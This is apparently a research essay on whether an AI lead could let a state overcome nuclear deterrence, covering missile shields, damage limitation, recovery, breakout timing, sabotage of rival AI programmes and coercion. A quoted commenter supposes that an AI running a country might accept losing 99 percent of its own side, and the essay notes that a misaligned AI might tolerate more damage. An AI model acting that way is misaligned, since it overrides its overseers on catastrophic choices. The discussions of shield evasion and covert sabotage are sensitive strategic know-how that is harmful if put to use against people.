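The study that Grego co-chaired concludes that many of the hard problems in missile defense will probably remain unsolved for 15 years or longer, even against North Korea. It doesn't consider a large AI lead. Its evidence on poor management and high prices would have little bearing on a country with far better engineers. Its physical arguments are more relevant, because AI can't slow a rival's missile or keep a satellite over one place.

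The rival can also make those physical limits worse. It could build missiles that burn out sooner, as the Soviet Union was doing in the 1980s, and fire them closer together. It could also shoot down the interceptors above its submarines and launch through the gap, though it would have to keep shooting as other interceptors moved in. Stein and colleagues call such a defence expensive and brittle, and think effective countermeasures are within easy reach of Russia and China. This doesn't settle which side could afford to keep going longer.

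Fearon's objection that nobody can rehearse a first strike applies only partly to missile defense. A state with an AI lead could test its defenses against its own missiles every week, which would reveal many flaws shared across the system. But it would have to guess what the rival's decoys looked like, and defenses that worked against every imitation could still fail against the real decoys.

Pimpale admits that a huge constellation would be impossible to disguise, which makes the shield a poor fit for a surprise attack. The rival would have years to raise its alert level, so more of its weapons would probably survive for the shield to stop.

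### Ways round a missile shield

A perfect missile shield would stop only missiles. Fearon argues that a threatened state could smuggle nuclear devices into the attacker's country, and Russia has already developed weapons meant to get past American defences.

| Means of delivery | How it avoids the shield | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-powered underwater drone | Travels beneath the sea | Reaches only coastal targets, and nobody outside Russia has confirmed that it works |
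| Burevestnik, a Russian nuclear-powered cruise missile | Flies within the atmosphere, with almost unlimited range in theory | Air defences may be able to catch it |
| Short-range missiles on ships near the coast | Give very little warning | The ships must get close without attracting attention |
| Smuggled or pre-positioned bombs | Are already in place | The owner may lose control of them, or the target may find them |

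Pimpale considers the Poseidon drone the least credible of Russia's threats. A first strike should destroy most of the submarines that carry it, and sensors good enough to find missile submarines could also find a large drone. But Pimpale says it is possible that Russia has already placed some on the seabed. A drone lying still with its reactor off would make very little noise, and it could remain a threat long after the war had ended.

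Smuggled bombs are harder to rule out, because the attacker would have to search every warehouse, harbour and shipping container instead of a few patrol areas. AI could help by analyzing cargo records and intercepted messages, but it would be looking for perhaps one object that a careful government had never mentioned electronically. Hinting at a planted bomb might be enough even if there were none, since the AI leader could never prove that it didn't exist.

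Still, governments have good reasons not to rely on this. A small, unsupervised team abroad would control a nuclear weapon, and its discovery in peacetime could start the war the weapon was supposed to prevent. A government that expected to lose its missiles, submarines and launchers anyway might accept those risks.

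## Limiting the damage and recovering quickly

An attacker with a good missile shield might still expect to lose a city or two. Premise 2 of the case for deterrence is that the AI leader's government would not accept such a loss for anything short of its own country's survival. An AI leader could try to undermine that premise through damage limitation, which means reducing the harm from retaliation without expecting to prevent all of it. It could destroy some of the rival's weapons, shoot down others, shelter its own people and rebuild quickly afterwards.

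### How many cities are too many

One school holds that a surviving force able to destroy even a few cities deters almost everything. The political scientist Robert Jervis helped develop this view in the 1980s, and Glaser and Fetter (2016) apply it to China in *Should the United States Reject MAD?* They quote McGeorge Bundy, who argued in 1969 that real political leaders would see any decision that cost them even one city as a terrible mistake, and that losing ten would be "a disaster beyond history". Winter-Levy similarly told 80,000 Hours that a single escaped submarine would probably rule out any meaningful victory.

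The other school thinks that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that governments will take more risks when they expect to lose fewer. *The Limits of Damage Limitation* (Green, Long and colleagues, 2017) is an exchange of letters on this point. In it, Kroenig argues that saving more people never stops mattering, since any president would want to protect as much of the country as possible. Brendan Green and Austin Long add that a state able to limit damage would come out of a nuclear war brutalised but functioning, while its opponent would not. The opponent would therefore expect that state to take more risks.

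American planners have long shared some of this thinking. Rowen's *National Security and the American Economy in the 1960's* listed limiting damage among the country's main military objectives, alongside deterring an attack. RAND's *Counterforce and Damage Limiting Capability in Central War 1970* considered what level of damage each superpower might tolerate. The government dropped damage limitation from its public doctrine as Soviet forces grew, but kept paying for weapons that could destroy Soviet ones.

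Clark Clifford, Lyndon Johnson's last defence secretary, told Johnson that the Soviets would "lose their deterrent" if the United States could cut its deaths from 120 million to between 10 and 40 million. Glaser and Fetter think Clifford was probably wrong. They ask what a president would do at the risk of 10 to 40 million deaths but not at the risk of 120 million.

They argue that Clifford confused two decisions. A leader choosing whether to start a confrontation compares the expected retaliation with doing nothing, and the prospect of losing one city may be enough to stop her. A leader who already believes the rival is about to fire compares the rival's possible first strike with the smaller but certain retaliation that would follow her own attack. Saving 80 million people is then a strong reason to attack. Bundy is probably right about the first leader and Kroenig about the second. A country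 that uses an AI lead to coerce a rival could start out facing the first decision and end up facing the second.

### What a smaller loss buys in a crisis

In the brinkmanship example, the coercer valued a change of government at 10, the defender valued its survival at 500, and each would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. The coercer would accept a 1 percent risk of nuclear war, and the defender would accept 33 percent. The table shows what happens if the coercer can reduce its loss from such a war, D.

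| Coercer's D | Risk it will run for a stake worth 10 | Stake at which it matches the defender's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 500 |
| 200 | 5% | 100 |
| 50 | 17% | 25 |
| 20 | 33% | 10 |

Cutting D from 1,000 to 50 raises the coercer's limit from 1 percent to 17 percent, which is still only half the defender's. The coercer would now outlast the defender if it valued the stake at more than 25, rather than more than 500. A government that thought a rival's AI project endangered its own country might well value it that highly. If the dispute doubled the defender's stake to 1,000, the defender would run a risk of up to 50 percent, and the coercer would need a stake above 50 to outlast it.

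All this assumes that the coercer is sure its protection will work. Green and Long say that the coercer needs only a reasonable chance of success, because the rival will then expect it to gamble. The arithmetic is less favorable to their claim. Suppose D is 50 if the protection works and 1,000 if it fails.

| Chance that the protection works | Expected D | Risk the coercer will run |
|---|---|---|
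| 50% | 525 | 2% |
| 90% | 145 | 6% |
| 99% | 60 | 14% |

An even chance of being nearly safe hardly changes the coercer's behaviour. Glaser and Fetter accept that the degree of vulnerability affects bargaining, but say that uncertainty about the protection should reduce its value, and these numbers support that claim. A rival that overestimated the protection might still give way.

Reducing the number of cities lost from twenty to one would cut D from 1,000 to 50 only if every city counted equally. Bundy's view implies that the first city lost counts for far more than the twentieth. If losing just one city puts D at 300, the coercer's limit is about 3 percent even if it protects the other nineteen.

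### Herman Kahn's postwar states

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, made the best-known case that a country could recover from a nuclear war and could therefore credibly threaten one. His 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War* contains a table headed "Tragic but Distinguishable Postwar States".

| American dead | Years until the economy recovers |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 |
| 5 million | 2 |
| 10 million | 5 |
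| 20 million | 10 |
| 40 million | 20 |
| 80 million | 50 |
| 160 million | 100 |

The United States had about 180 million people at the time, so the last row describes a country that has lost nearly everyone. Kahn thought preparation could keep the country near the top of the table. According to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear Philosopher*, he proposed underground factories and caverns where New Yorkers could wait out an attack. He imagined a president objecting that almost all American cities would be destroyed, and answered, "we've built some spares". *Herman Kahn in fact and fiction* (2011) describes his plan to measure the contamination in food and keep the cleanest for children and pregnant women.

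Civil defence was meant partly to make American threats believable. In a 1960 magazine article, Kahn warned that the United States might soon be unwilling to accept a Soviet retaliatory blow, whatever the provocation. He argued that it would then in effect have signed a non-aggression treaty, with almost 200 million Americans as hostages, and could no longer credibly threaten war over Berlin. RAND's *Report on a Study of Non-Military Defense* (1958) had also suggested that civil defence might give the country more freedom of action.

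Kahn's favourite precedent for recovery was the Soviet Union. *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), a collection of extracts, includes his account of Germany occupying territory that held 40 percent of the Soviet population and industry. The Soviet Union lost a third of its wealth in the Second World War and, by Kahn's account, rebuilt in six years.

The book appalled many readers. James Newman, reviewing it in *Scientific American*, called it a moral tract on mass murder, and a critic in *The New York Review of Books* said that most readers found it cold-blooded. *Herman Kahn in fact and fiction*, which strongly favors Kahn, replies that the table supports restraint by showing how much worse a war against cities would be than a war against military targets. That is a fair reading of Kahn's purpose, but it doesn't show that his recovery times were right.

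The practical objections have lasted better than the outrage. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, which Congress's Office of Technology Assessment published in 1979, found that conditions would keep getting worse for some time after the war ended, and that the effects nobody can calculate matter at least as much as those analysts try to measure. In a chapter reproduced by Atomic Archive, the study accepts that a few million people could sustain a reasonably modern economy in favourable circumstances. But the survivors would be disproportionately rural, would lack some key skills, and might not manage to organise themselves.

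The historical evidence on recovery is inconclusive. Hirshleifer (1965), in *Economic Recovery*, expected a period of privation but thought the record did not justify pessimism about eventual recovery. Ćorić and Škrabić Perić (2024), in *Recovery from economic disasters*, studied 180 economic disasters in 38 countries over two centuries and found large and remarkably persistent losses. The average loss of output rose above 26 percent in the first few years. None of those countries had lost its ten largest cities in an hour. Neither had the Soviet Union in the Second World War, which had months to move factories east and kept a working government throughout.

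### How AI could speed up recovery

The literature on the AI version of Kahn's argument is thin. One clear statement of it is a one-paragraph comment on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay on whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. The commenter points out that a country can disperse its AI infrastructure and restore any destroyed AI system from a backup or a surviving copy. An AI in charge of such a country might accept losing 99 percent of its own side if the enemy lost everything, because the remaining 1 percent could rebuild without opposition. Another reader complains that most writing on AI and deterrence never considers how an automated, exponentially growing industrial base would change the problem.

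A fuller version of the argument answers the Office of Technology Assessment's worry about skills. Today, an attack that destroys a city also kills its surgeons and engineers. If AI systems had the same expertise, a copy in a bunker a thousand kilometres away would work as well as the original. Robots could clear contaminated ground, and factories could make medicines and grow food indoors.

Speed would come from how fast the surviving industry could reproduce itself. If it doubles every T years, a country that has lost a share f of its industry needs

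T × log₂(1 / (1 − f))

years to get back to where it was. Kahn's figures for the Soviet Union, which lost a third and took six years, imply that T was about 10.

| Share of industry lost | Recovery if industry doubles every 10 years | Recovery if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | 6 years | 7 months |
| Half | 10 years | 1 year |
| 90% | 33 years | 3.3 years |
| 99% | 66 years | 6.6 years |

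On these assumptions, recovering from even the commenter's 99 percent loss would take less than seven years. But nobody has built an industrial base that doubles every year, and the formula assumes that the surviving part contains a little of everything, while production in real economies is more concentrated. Glaser and Fetter calculate that ten 200-kiloton warheads, aimed at the centres of the ten largest American cities, would end economic activity in areas that produce more than a third of national output. Much of the rest depends on those areas for parts, finance and transport.

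A restored AI also needs chips and electricity. If the few plants that make advanced chips were destroyed, even perfect backups would be of limited use until someone rebuilt the plants. An AI leader could build spare plants, which would be more sensible than Kahn's spare cities if construction had become very cheap. But the rival could target the spares once it found them.

Faster recovery would strengthen one part of Kroenig's case. Glaser and Fetter had objected that the extra survivors might face lives of "misery, famine, and disease", so saving them would be worth less than saving people in today's United States. They also said that damage limitation might cost hundreds of billions of dollars a decade. Both objections would be weaker for a very rich country that could feed and rehouse its survivors within months.

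### What recovery cannot restore

Rapid recovery can replace destroyed factories but not the people killed. Glaser and Fetter cite calculations that 40 one-megaton warheads could kill 20 percent of the American population, which would now be nearly 70 million people. Suppose that deaths account for 800 of the coercer's original D of 1,000. Even if the coercer could rebuild everything else instantly and for free, D would still be 800, and it would run a risk of 1.2 percent instead of 1 percent. Rapid recovery therefore can't account for most of the reduction in D from 1,000 to 50, unless the leadership cares little about the deaths.

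The Hoover Institution credits Kahn with showing that civil defence can reduce casualties by orders of magnitude, but shelters only protect people who are inside when the warheads arrive. An attacker that filled its shelters the day before would warn its rival. If it waited until it had launched its missiles, it would have perhaps half an hour, or less if the rival fired from a nearby submarine. Evacuation takes even longer, and a Cato Institute paper questioned whether it was a viable strategy.

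Some leaders might tolerate more damage than others. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts, in a reply to the commenter, that a democratic United States would attack only if it was almost certain to escape a catastrophic response. An authoritarian government might accept more damage, and a misaligned AI more still. It also argues that a government may gamble more readily with its civilians' safety once machines do the work and the fighting, because it no longer needs civilians for either. It treats deliberate nuclear war as less of a concern than leaders becoming more willing to seize resources or negotiate through brinkmanship.

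That worry seems reasonable, but retaliation deters by threatening what a government's leaders value. If they are indifferent to their cities, the rival could aim at command bunkers, power stations and chip plants instead. These may be harder to destroy than a city, though there are fewer of them.

Leaders may also hesitate because of the harm they would do to others. In a passage that Wohlstetter reprints, Kahn suspected that most governments would prefer to spare enemy cities, because almost nobody wants to be remembered as "the first man to kill 100,000 people".

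### Smoke and harvests

A nuclear attack could hurt the attacker even if nobody fired back. Burning cities produce soot, and if enough of it reaches the stratosphere it can block sunlight for years and ruin harvests around the world. Researchers call the extreme case nuclear winter.

Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues published the best-known recent estimates of famine after a nuclear war in *Nature Food* in 2022. In their smallest case, India and Pakistan explode 100 weapons of 15 kilotons each over cities, which puts 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere and could starve about 255 million people. In their largest case, a war between the United States and Russia produces 150 million tonnes of soot and could kill more than 5 billion people.

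Other scientists think these figures are based on too high an estimate of soot. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a hypothetical war between India and Pakistan and found that too little smoke would rise high enough to change the climate much. Robock's group replied that the Los Alamos team had modelled an area with too little to burn. The two groups disagree about how much fuel a modern city contains and how high its smoke would rise, and no one can run an experiment to settle it.

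For an AI leader, the risk of nuclear winter depends on the kind of attack. Accurate, low-yield warheads aimed at remote silos might start few large fires. Strikes on ports, airfields and command centres near cities would start many more, and so would the rival's retaliation. A rich country could stockpile food or learn to produce it without sunlight, but its allies would starve unless it fed them too.

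In Tan's rule for first strikes, climate damage from the attacker's own warheads belongs in I, the cost of striking, rather than with retaliation, because the attacker suffers it even when the strike succeeds completely. With a 95 percent chance of success and I at 10, the prize had to be worth more than 63. If lost harvests raised I to 200, the prize would have to be worth more than 263.

### Preparations that rivals can see

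Glaser and Fetter's main objection to damage limitation is that pursuing it makes war more likely. The rival may conclude that an attack is coming and fire early, or give its officers more freedom to launch. How much this matters depends on how well the protection works. If a programme cuts D from 1,000 to 600, the country is worse off if the chance of war rises by more than two-thirds. If the programme cuts D to 50, the chance of war would have to rise more than twentyfold to leave the country worse off.

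Green and Long doubt that American restraint would earn much goodwill from China. They note that China drew hostile conclusions from a regional American missile defence that plainly didn't threaten its long-range missiles. Many of the sensors needed for damage limitation also have other uses, so China would probably suspect the United States of pursuing damage limitation whatever Washington said.

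A government that empties its cities during a crisis looks as though it is about to attack, but dispersed factories, spare power stations and backup data centres look like ordinary investment. An AI leader might build them for purely commercial reasons, and its rivals would still have to plan for the protection they provided. Cutting D from 1,000 to 50 would also take years, during which the country would have enough protection to frighten its rivals but too little to save most of its people.

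## Whether threatened states can restore their deterrent in time

An AI leader would need years to build a missile shield or scatter its factories, and its rivals could use those years to repair their deterrents. The result depends on how fast the leader turns better AI into working hardware and how fast a rival deploys countermeasures. If the leader is faster, the rival faces a window of vulnerability, a period in which the leader could disarm it or survive its retaliation with acceptable damage.

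Suppose the leader takes L years to field a new system, and the rival takes N years to notice and another R years to respond. The window lasts N + R − L years, and there is no window if that number is zero or less. For example, suppose the leader takes three years and the rival notices after one. If the rival needs only decoys, which take six months, there is no window. If it needs a new class of submarine, which takes six years, the window lasts four years. If the rival learns of the system only on the day it starts working, the window lasts six months even if decoys are enough.

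According to Pimpale, the United States briefly had a window like this over the Soviet Union in the 1950s. Later weapons mostly arrived slowly enough for both sides to adapt. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a scenario in which the United States got a finished intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviets still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. The United States would have been strongly tempted to strike before the Soviets diversified their forces, and the Soviets would have been tempted to preempt that attack.

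A period of vulnerability in one part of a nuclear force may not matter, though. In the late 1970s, American critics warned that accurate Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy US silos. Perhaps the missiles could have done so, but US submarines were still safe and no attack came.

### How long a breakout would take

Breakout time is how long a state would need to turn a large enough AI lead into a usable disarming capability. Pimpale estimates two to five years. The lower figure is hard to reconcile with Pimpale's estimate that building the missile defence needed to make a disarming strike viable would take three to five years.

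AI can't shorten every step of a weapons programme equally. Pimpale cites Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to that part's share of the total time. If a ten-year programme spends seven years on design and three on testing and construction, AI that did the design work ten times faster would cut the total to 3.7 years, and even instant design would leave three years of testing and construction.

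Pimpale sets the scenario between 2032 and 2038 and expects AI to complete multi-day tasks independently only in the early 2030s. That forecast already looks too slow. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how long a skilled person would need for tasks at which AI models succeed half the time (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). On largely software tasks, this length is doubling about every 3.6 months and now reaches up to 27 hours for public models, or more than three working days.

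Pimpale used a stricter starting point of one hour in 2026, at 80 percent reliability. If that measure doubled at the same pace, it would reach three working days in about 17 months, or by late 2027.

AI is also speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined by how much. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research is probably responsible for most of the change. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

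These measurements mean a breakout could start several years earlier than Pimpale assumed, when rivals would be less prepared. They are little help in estimating how long the breakout would take, since they don't cover factories, rocket launches or sea trials.

The lead would also have to last until the weapons were built. Pimpale puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If that gap stayed the same, then seven months into the American programme China would have AI as good as the AI that designed the American weapons. Even if the programme took only two years, China would have the remaining 17 months to design countermeasures with that AI. A disarming capability therefore seems to need a lead measured in years, or one that keeps growing.

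Pimpale thinks the lead could grow, because governments might stop AI companies from leaking secrets to each other and because better AI helps build its successor. Faster progress would also make the same seven-month lead matter more. If the length of tasks that AI can handle keeps doubling at its current rate, the leader's models could handle tasks almost four times as long as the follower's could. If the doubling time halved, they could handle tasks about 15 times as long.

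### The cost-exchange ratio

Even a lagging state that responds in time may not be able to afford to keep responding. The cost-exchange ratio is what one side must spend to counter each dollar the other spends on weapons. In Pimpale's example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the lagging state can ruin the defender financially by building more missiles. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, the defender spends only 10 cents to counter each dollar the lagging state spends.

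The example assumes one interceptor per missile, which is unrealistic. It also leaves out the first strike, which would destroy most of the rival's new missiles before launch. The table shows what the leader must spend on interceptors for each dollar the rival spends on missiles. Real long-range missiles cost far more than $1 million, so the last column uses $50 million as a round figure.

| Defence against each surviving missile | $1m missiles, all survive | $1m missiles, 1 in 20 survives | $50m missiles, 1 in 20 survives |
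|---|---|---|---|
| One $10m interceptor | $10 | 50 cents | 1 cent |
| One $100,000 interceptor | 10 cents | Half a cent | Almost nothing |
| Forty $100,000 interceptors, for one warhead and nine decoys | $4 | 20 cents | Less than 1 cent |
| 1,600 interceptors in orbit, at $200,000 each | $320 | $16 | 32 cents |

The last row combines the American Physical Society's requirement for stopping one solid-fuelled missile with Pimpale's prices for building and launching interceptors. It overstates the cost of stopping missiles fired from different places or at different times, because the same satellites could intercept several of them.

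Cheap interceptors alone would therefore not reverse the ratio, and a shield in space still loses badly to an intact arsenal of cheap missiles. The leader does much better if it can destroy 95 percent of the missiles on the ground, so Pimpale's conclusion depends on that strike at least as much as on the price of interceptors. The rival can also spend its money on alternatives to missiles, such as decoys or keeping more submarines at sea.

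A much richer country may still be able to afford a bad spending ratio. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, so if the United States had to spend $16 for every dollar Russia spent, the two countries would be spending almost the same share of their incomes.

### What a rival would notice

Some preparations give years of warning and others might give none.

| Leader's programme | Likely time | What a rival could see |
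|---|---|---|
| 100,000 interceptors in orbit | 3–5 years, or a decade or more | About 1,000 flights by very large rockets |
| Networks of satellites and undersea sensors | 2–4 years | Launches, cables and drones, though perhaps not their purpose |
| New analysis of data already held | Perhaps days or months | Probably nothing |

Intelligence agencies hold years of satellite pictures, intercepted messages and sonar recordings that nobody has fully examined. A better model could search all of it without any new satellite launches. An agency could also test the model in secret by having it locate a launcher on a past date when the agency already knows where the launcher was.

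Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, thinks AI can combine data from hacked phones, cameras, drones and satellites to track military targets that survive by moving. Bracken compares this to American car insurers, which offer a discount to customers who install a phone app, then use its data to learn how fast each customer accelerates and whether a teenager is driving.

The comparison makes the attacker's task look easier than it is, since drivers agree to install the app and missile crews can leave their phones at home. But the crews' families, suppliers and guards have phones too, and patterns in how those phones move or are used might reveal when a unit is about to leave its garrison. Bracken also doubts that any such advantage lasts, because rivals copy it or find a counter. Rivals are less likely to do either if they never learn that the method exists.

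Secret analysis would help most against mobile launchers and command systems. It couldn't find a submarine that no sensor had recorded, and it couldn't shoot down a missile. A state leading in AI that wanted to be safe from retaliation would probably still need some hardware that its rivals can see, such as sensors or interceptors.

### Which states could keep up

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* ranks nuclear-armed states by how hard it would be for an AI-leading United States to overcome their deterrents. China ranks as the hardest, followed by Russia and then the states with smaller arsenals. China has fewer warheads than Russia, but it could use its own AI industry to automate its factories and invent new weapons. The essay treats a deterrent as a way to gain time. A state that leaves its enemy uncertain can use the delay to strengthen its forces, which prolongs the delay. A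 state without AI gets the same delay but can't use it well.

The ranking applies to a contest that lasts many years. In the next few years, Russia would probably be harder to disarm than China, because it has seven times as many usable warheads and keeps far more of them deployed.

China has shown that it can expand its nuclear arsenal quickly. Kroenig and Rosenstein write in *Nuclear priorities for the Trump administration* (2026) that the United States will soon need to deter two adversaries with arsenals as large as its own. The trend is clearly in that direction, but "soon" is an exaggeration, because China would need six times its present stockpile to match the American one.

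Russia's weakness in AI may also matter less than the essay suggests. Pimpale expects Russia to rely on openly released models, because using another country's private models in its military would be a security risk. Many of Russia's best countermeasures, such as buried cables and longer submarine patrols, need little AI. China might supply Russia with chips and models, since an American government that had disarmed Russia could try to disarm China next.

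The six smaller arsenals don't belong in a single category. France always has a missile submarine at sea, so it might be much harder for China to disarm with an AI lead than North Korea would be for the United States with the same lead. The essay is more convincing about economic dependence, because China already has leverage over North Korea through coal and food, whatever happens to the North's missiles.

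### Ways to keep a deterrent

The simplest response is to build more weapons, as the Soviet Union did when the United States worked on missile defence. Pimpale expects this to work for a while, because even a country with weak AI knows how to make warheads and missiles. Earlier arms races ended in treaties partly because both sides found racing expensive. If AI keeps cutting one side's costs, that side has less reason to stop. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* lists arms racing among the ways AI could already be raising the risk of war.

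A state can raise its alert level much faster than it can build new weapons, so it could rely on that until they are ready, but it would run a higher risk of accidents in the meantime.

Pimpale considers a last resort in which a state threatens to explode bombs on its own territory that are designed to spread as much fallout as possible. No missile shield could stop them, and Pimpale thinks the threat might deter even a state with a strong AI lead. But most of the fallout would land nearby, so the government would mainly be threatening its own people.

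A treaty could cap satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research. The leader would be giving up more, so the rival would have to offer something in return, perhaps minerals, access to its markets or claims in space. It might have to offer far more than the current gap seems to justify, because the leader would compare the offer with what it could extract after a few more years of progress.

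The assurance dilemma applies here too, since the leader could later break its promise. Pimpale suggests that the leader put up collateral, such as recent missile designs or an AI model, which the rival would receive if the leader cheated. But the collateral would lose value as the leader's technology advanced, so the two sides would have to keep renewing it.

Limits on AI itself would be the hardest to verify. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter in Kreps and colleagues, point out that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to examine each country's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards, such as distinct hardware, that would make military systems recognisable. Limits on space-based interceptors would be easier to verify, because other countries can count satellites from the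 ground.

A rival could instead try to slow the leader's AI programme. Oscar Delaney of the think tank IAPS describes options that escalate from cyberattacks through covert sabotage and assassinations to missile strikes. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the rival, and gives a 70 percent chance that China comes to expect disempowerment. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that it acts forcefully enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If China does act, he gives a 60 percent chance that Washington backs down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 percent. He adds that Russia may have more reason to attack than China, because Russia can't compete in AI.

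Six months is short compared with a breakout of two to five years, but it would nearly cancel a seven-month lead. Pimpale also thinks sabotage could delay the leader by several months, and notes that a spy agency caught sabotaging a laboratory would lose the access it needed to steal the laboratory's work. Pimpale says attacks on data centres have to come early, since existing models take little computing power to run. That may be true of one copy, but running enough copies to redesign a country's armed forces would still take a lot of data centres, so late attacks could do more damage than Pimpale suggests.

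In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry resilient enough that attacking it achieves little. They blame the AGI race on the expectation that whoever reaches AGI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Resilience would discourage sabotage, but rivals who still expected the winner to gain that advantage would have fewer options short of war.

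### When fear is enough

Karl Mueller argues in Kreps and colleagues that a rival state could take preventive action because it fears a disarming strike, even if such a strike is not technically feasible.

Suppose, as before, that a government values its survival at 500 and would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. Sabotaging the leader's AI programme would end the threat but carry a 10 percent risk of nuclear war, an expected loss of 100. If the government thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the leader will otherwise disarm and overthrow it, the expected loss from waiting is 150, so it sabotages the programme, even if the true chance is zero. If it puts the chance at 10 percent, the expected loss from waiting is 50, so it holds back.

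Mueller sees three ways to prevent such attacks: protecting AI facilities, threatening retaliation and reassuring the rival. Threats work poorly against sabotage that nobody can trace.

Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the survey experiments on automated launch, describes how beliefs about AI change over time in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). During an early period of hype, people trust a technology more than they should. In 2003, for example, American Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft after their system misidentified the planes. Disappointment can then produce a trust gap, in which people underrate a technology that has improved. With enough experience, their expectations come to match what it can do.

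Horowitz worries most about overconfidence. A state leading in AI might wrongly believe its software had located every launcher, and take more chances in a crisis. There could also be a trust gap, in which a threatened state rejects a warning system that could have exposed a false alarm.

Horowitz also expects states that doubt their second-strike capability to take greater risks with AI in their nuclear forces, and suggests that North Korea, Pakistan and Russia may be more tempted to do so than the United States. Horowitz acknowledges that there is hardly any evidence for this yet. If the prediction is right, an AI leader that undermined its rivals' confidence in their ability to retaliate would push them towards the least reliable uses of AI.

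Faster AI progress could reduce or increase the danger. Sarah Kreps argues in a multi-author volume that the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows what rivals can do, so a quick and open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that speed makes countries cut corners on safety. Speed also gives a rival less time to repair its forces, and the benefit Kreps describes would have to outweigh that loss.

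Horowitz recommends modest agreements. For example, states could promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, and they could share information about incidents with autonomous weapons through a system modelled on a Cold War agreement about naval encounters. He concedes that states with insecure arsenals may refuse to give up automatic launch, because they have the most to fear from an attack on their leaders.

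## Coercing nuclear rivals over lesser stakes

An AI leader that cannot disarm a rival could still press it over things the rival would not risk nuclear war to keep. In the earlier brinkmanship example, the defender would accept a 33 percent risk for a stake worth 500, but only about half a percent for a stake worth 5. Most disputes between states, such as those over tariffs or fishing rights, are much closer to the second case.

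### The stability-instability paradox

The political scientist Glenn Snyder pointed out in 1965 that secure nuclear forces could make small conflicts more likely. If neither side dares to start a major war and each expects the other to prevent escalation, a small clash looks fairly safe. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox. During the Cold War, the superpowers avoided open war with each other but backed opposite sides in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan.

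Statistical studies disagree about how nuclear weapons affect conflict between states that both have them. Robert Rauchhaus found in 2009 that pairs of nuclear states fought far fewer wars than other pairs but had more low-level conflicts. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller re-examined the question in 2015 and found no significant effect on either. Geography may also matter. In *The U.S.-China Stability-Instability Paradox*, Hiim and Tunsjø (2025) find that the United States and China are more likely to fight a limited conventional war in East Asian waters than the Cold War superpowers were to fight on land in Europe, and that such a war could escalate to a limited use of nuclear weapons.

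The paradox favours the side with better conventional forces, because the weaker side needs the threat of escalation to offset its disadvantage. An AI leader could benefit from this, but only while its rival thinks its own deterrent is safe. A rival that fears a disarming strike may interpret a raid on one radar station as the start of that strike. Building a missile shield and hunting for the rival's submarines feeds this fear, which makes it more dangerous for the leader to press smaller demands.

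### Ways to press a nuclear rival

A fait accompli is a limited seizure of territory that one state completes before the other can respond, hoping the other won't think taking it back is worth a fight. This reverses Schelling's problem of compellence, because the state that took the territory only has to stay there, while the former owner has to make it leave.

The political scientist Dan Altman collected data on 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024 for his book *Taking Territory*. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), he finds that large conquests have become rarer since 1945, while small seizures have continued and the fait accompli is now the usual method. Miscalculated faits accomplis have started many wars. The data cover all states, so they provide little evidence of how a nuclear power would respond.

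In the clearest case of one nuclear state seizing territory from another, Pakistani troops secretly occupied mountain positions near Kargil in 1999, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India retook much of the ground without crossing the line, and Pakistan withdrew from the rest under American pressure.

In a 2018 presentation for NSI, a defence research company, Altman warned that a state can deter an invasion and still fail to deter a fait accompli. He thinks the best answer is often a tripwire, a small force that an attacker would have to kill or capture, like the Western garrison in Cold War Berlin. A tripwire would remove much of the advantage AI gives an attacker, because drones that could seize an empty island without casualties could not do so if fifty soldiers lived there. A garrison of robots would probably work less well, since few governments would risk nuclear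 war over destroyed robots.

A leader could also use salami tactics, making a series of small demands, none of which seems worth a confrontation. Schelling's example was a child who is told to stay out of the water, dips in his feet, then stands up, then wades a little deeper.

A country with an AI lead could also try deniable sabotage. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that automated attacks, each too ambiguous to blame on anyone, could wear down a rival's industry and military research. This might weaken the rival, but it is a poor way to extract a concession, because the target has to know whose demand to obey. The attacker's denials also wouldn't be very convincing if it were the only country with the skill to carry out the attacks.

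Sanctions and technology controls are slower but carry less risk of war, and the leader can lift them in return for compliance. But the target can retaliate in kind. In October 2025, China tightened its controls on rare-earth exports, and within weeks Washington suspended a new rule that extended US export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China suspended its new controls too.

### What a leader might demand

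This table lists aims roughly from least to most threatening to the rival. The order is a judgement, since nobody has tested it.

| Aim | What an AI lead adds | Where resistance would probably harden |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standards | Systems that other countries want to adopt anyway | Standards that let the leader spy on the rival's networks or switch them off |
| Trade terms | Chips, models and goods that are hard to get elsewhere | Loss of food, fuel or the income that keeps the regime in power |
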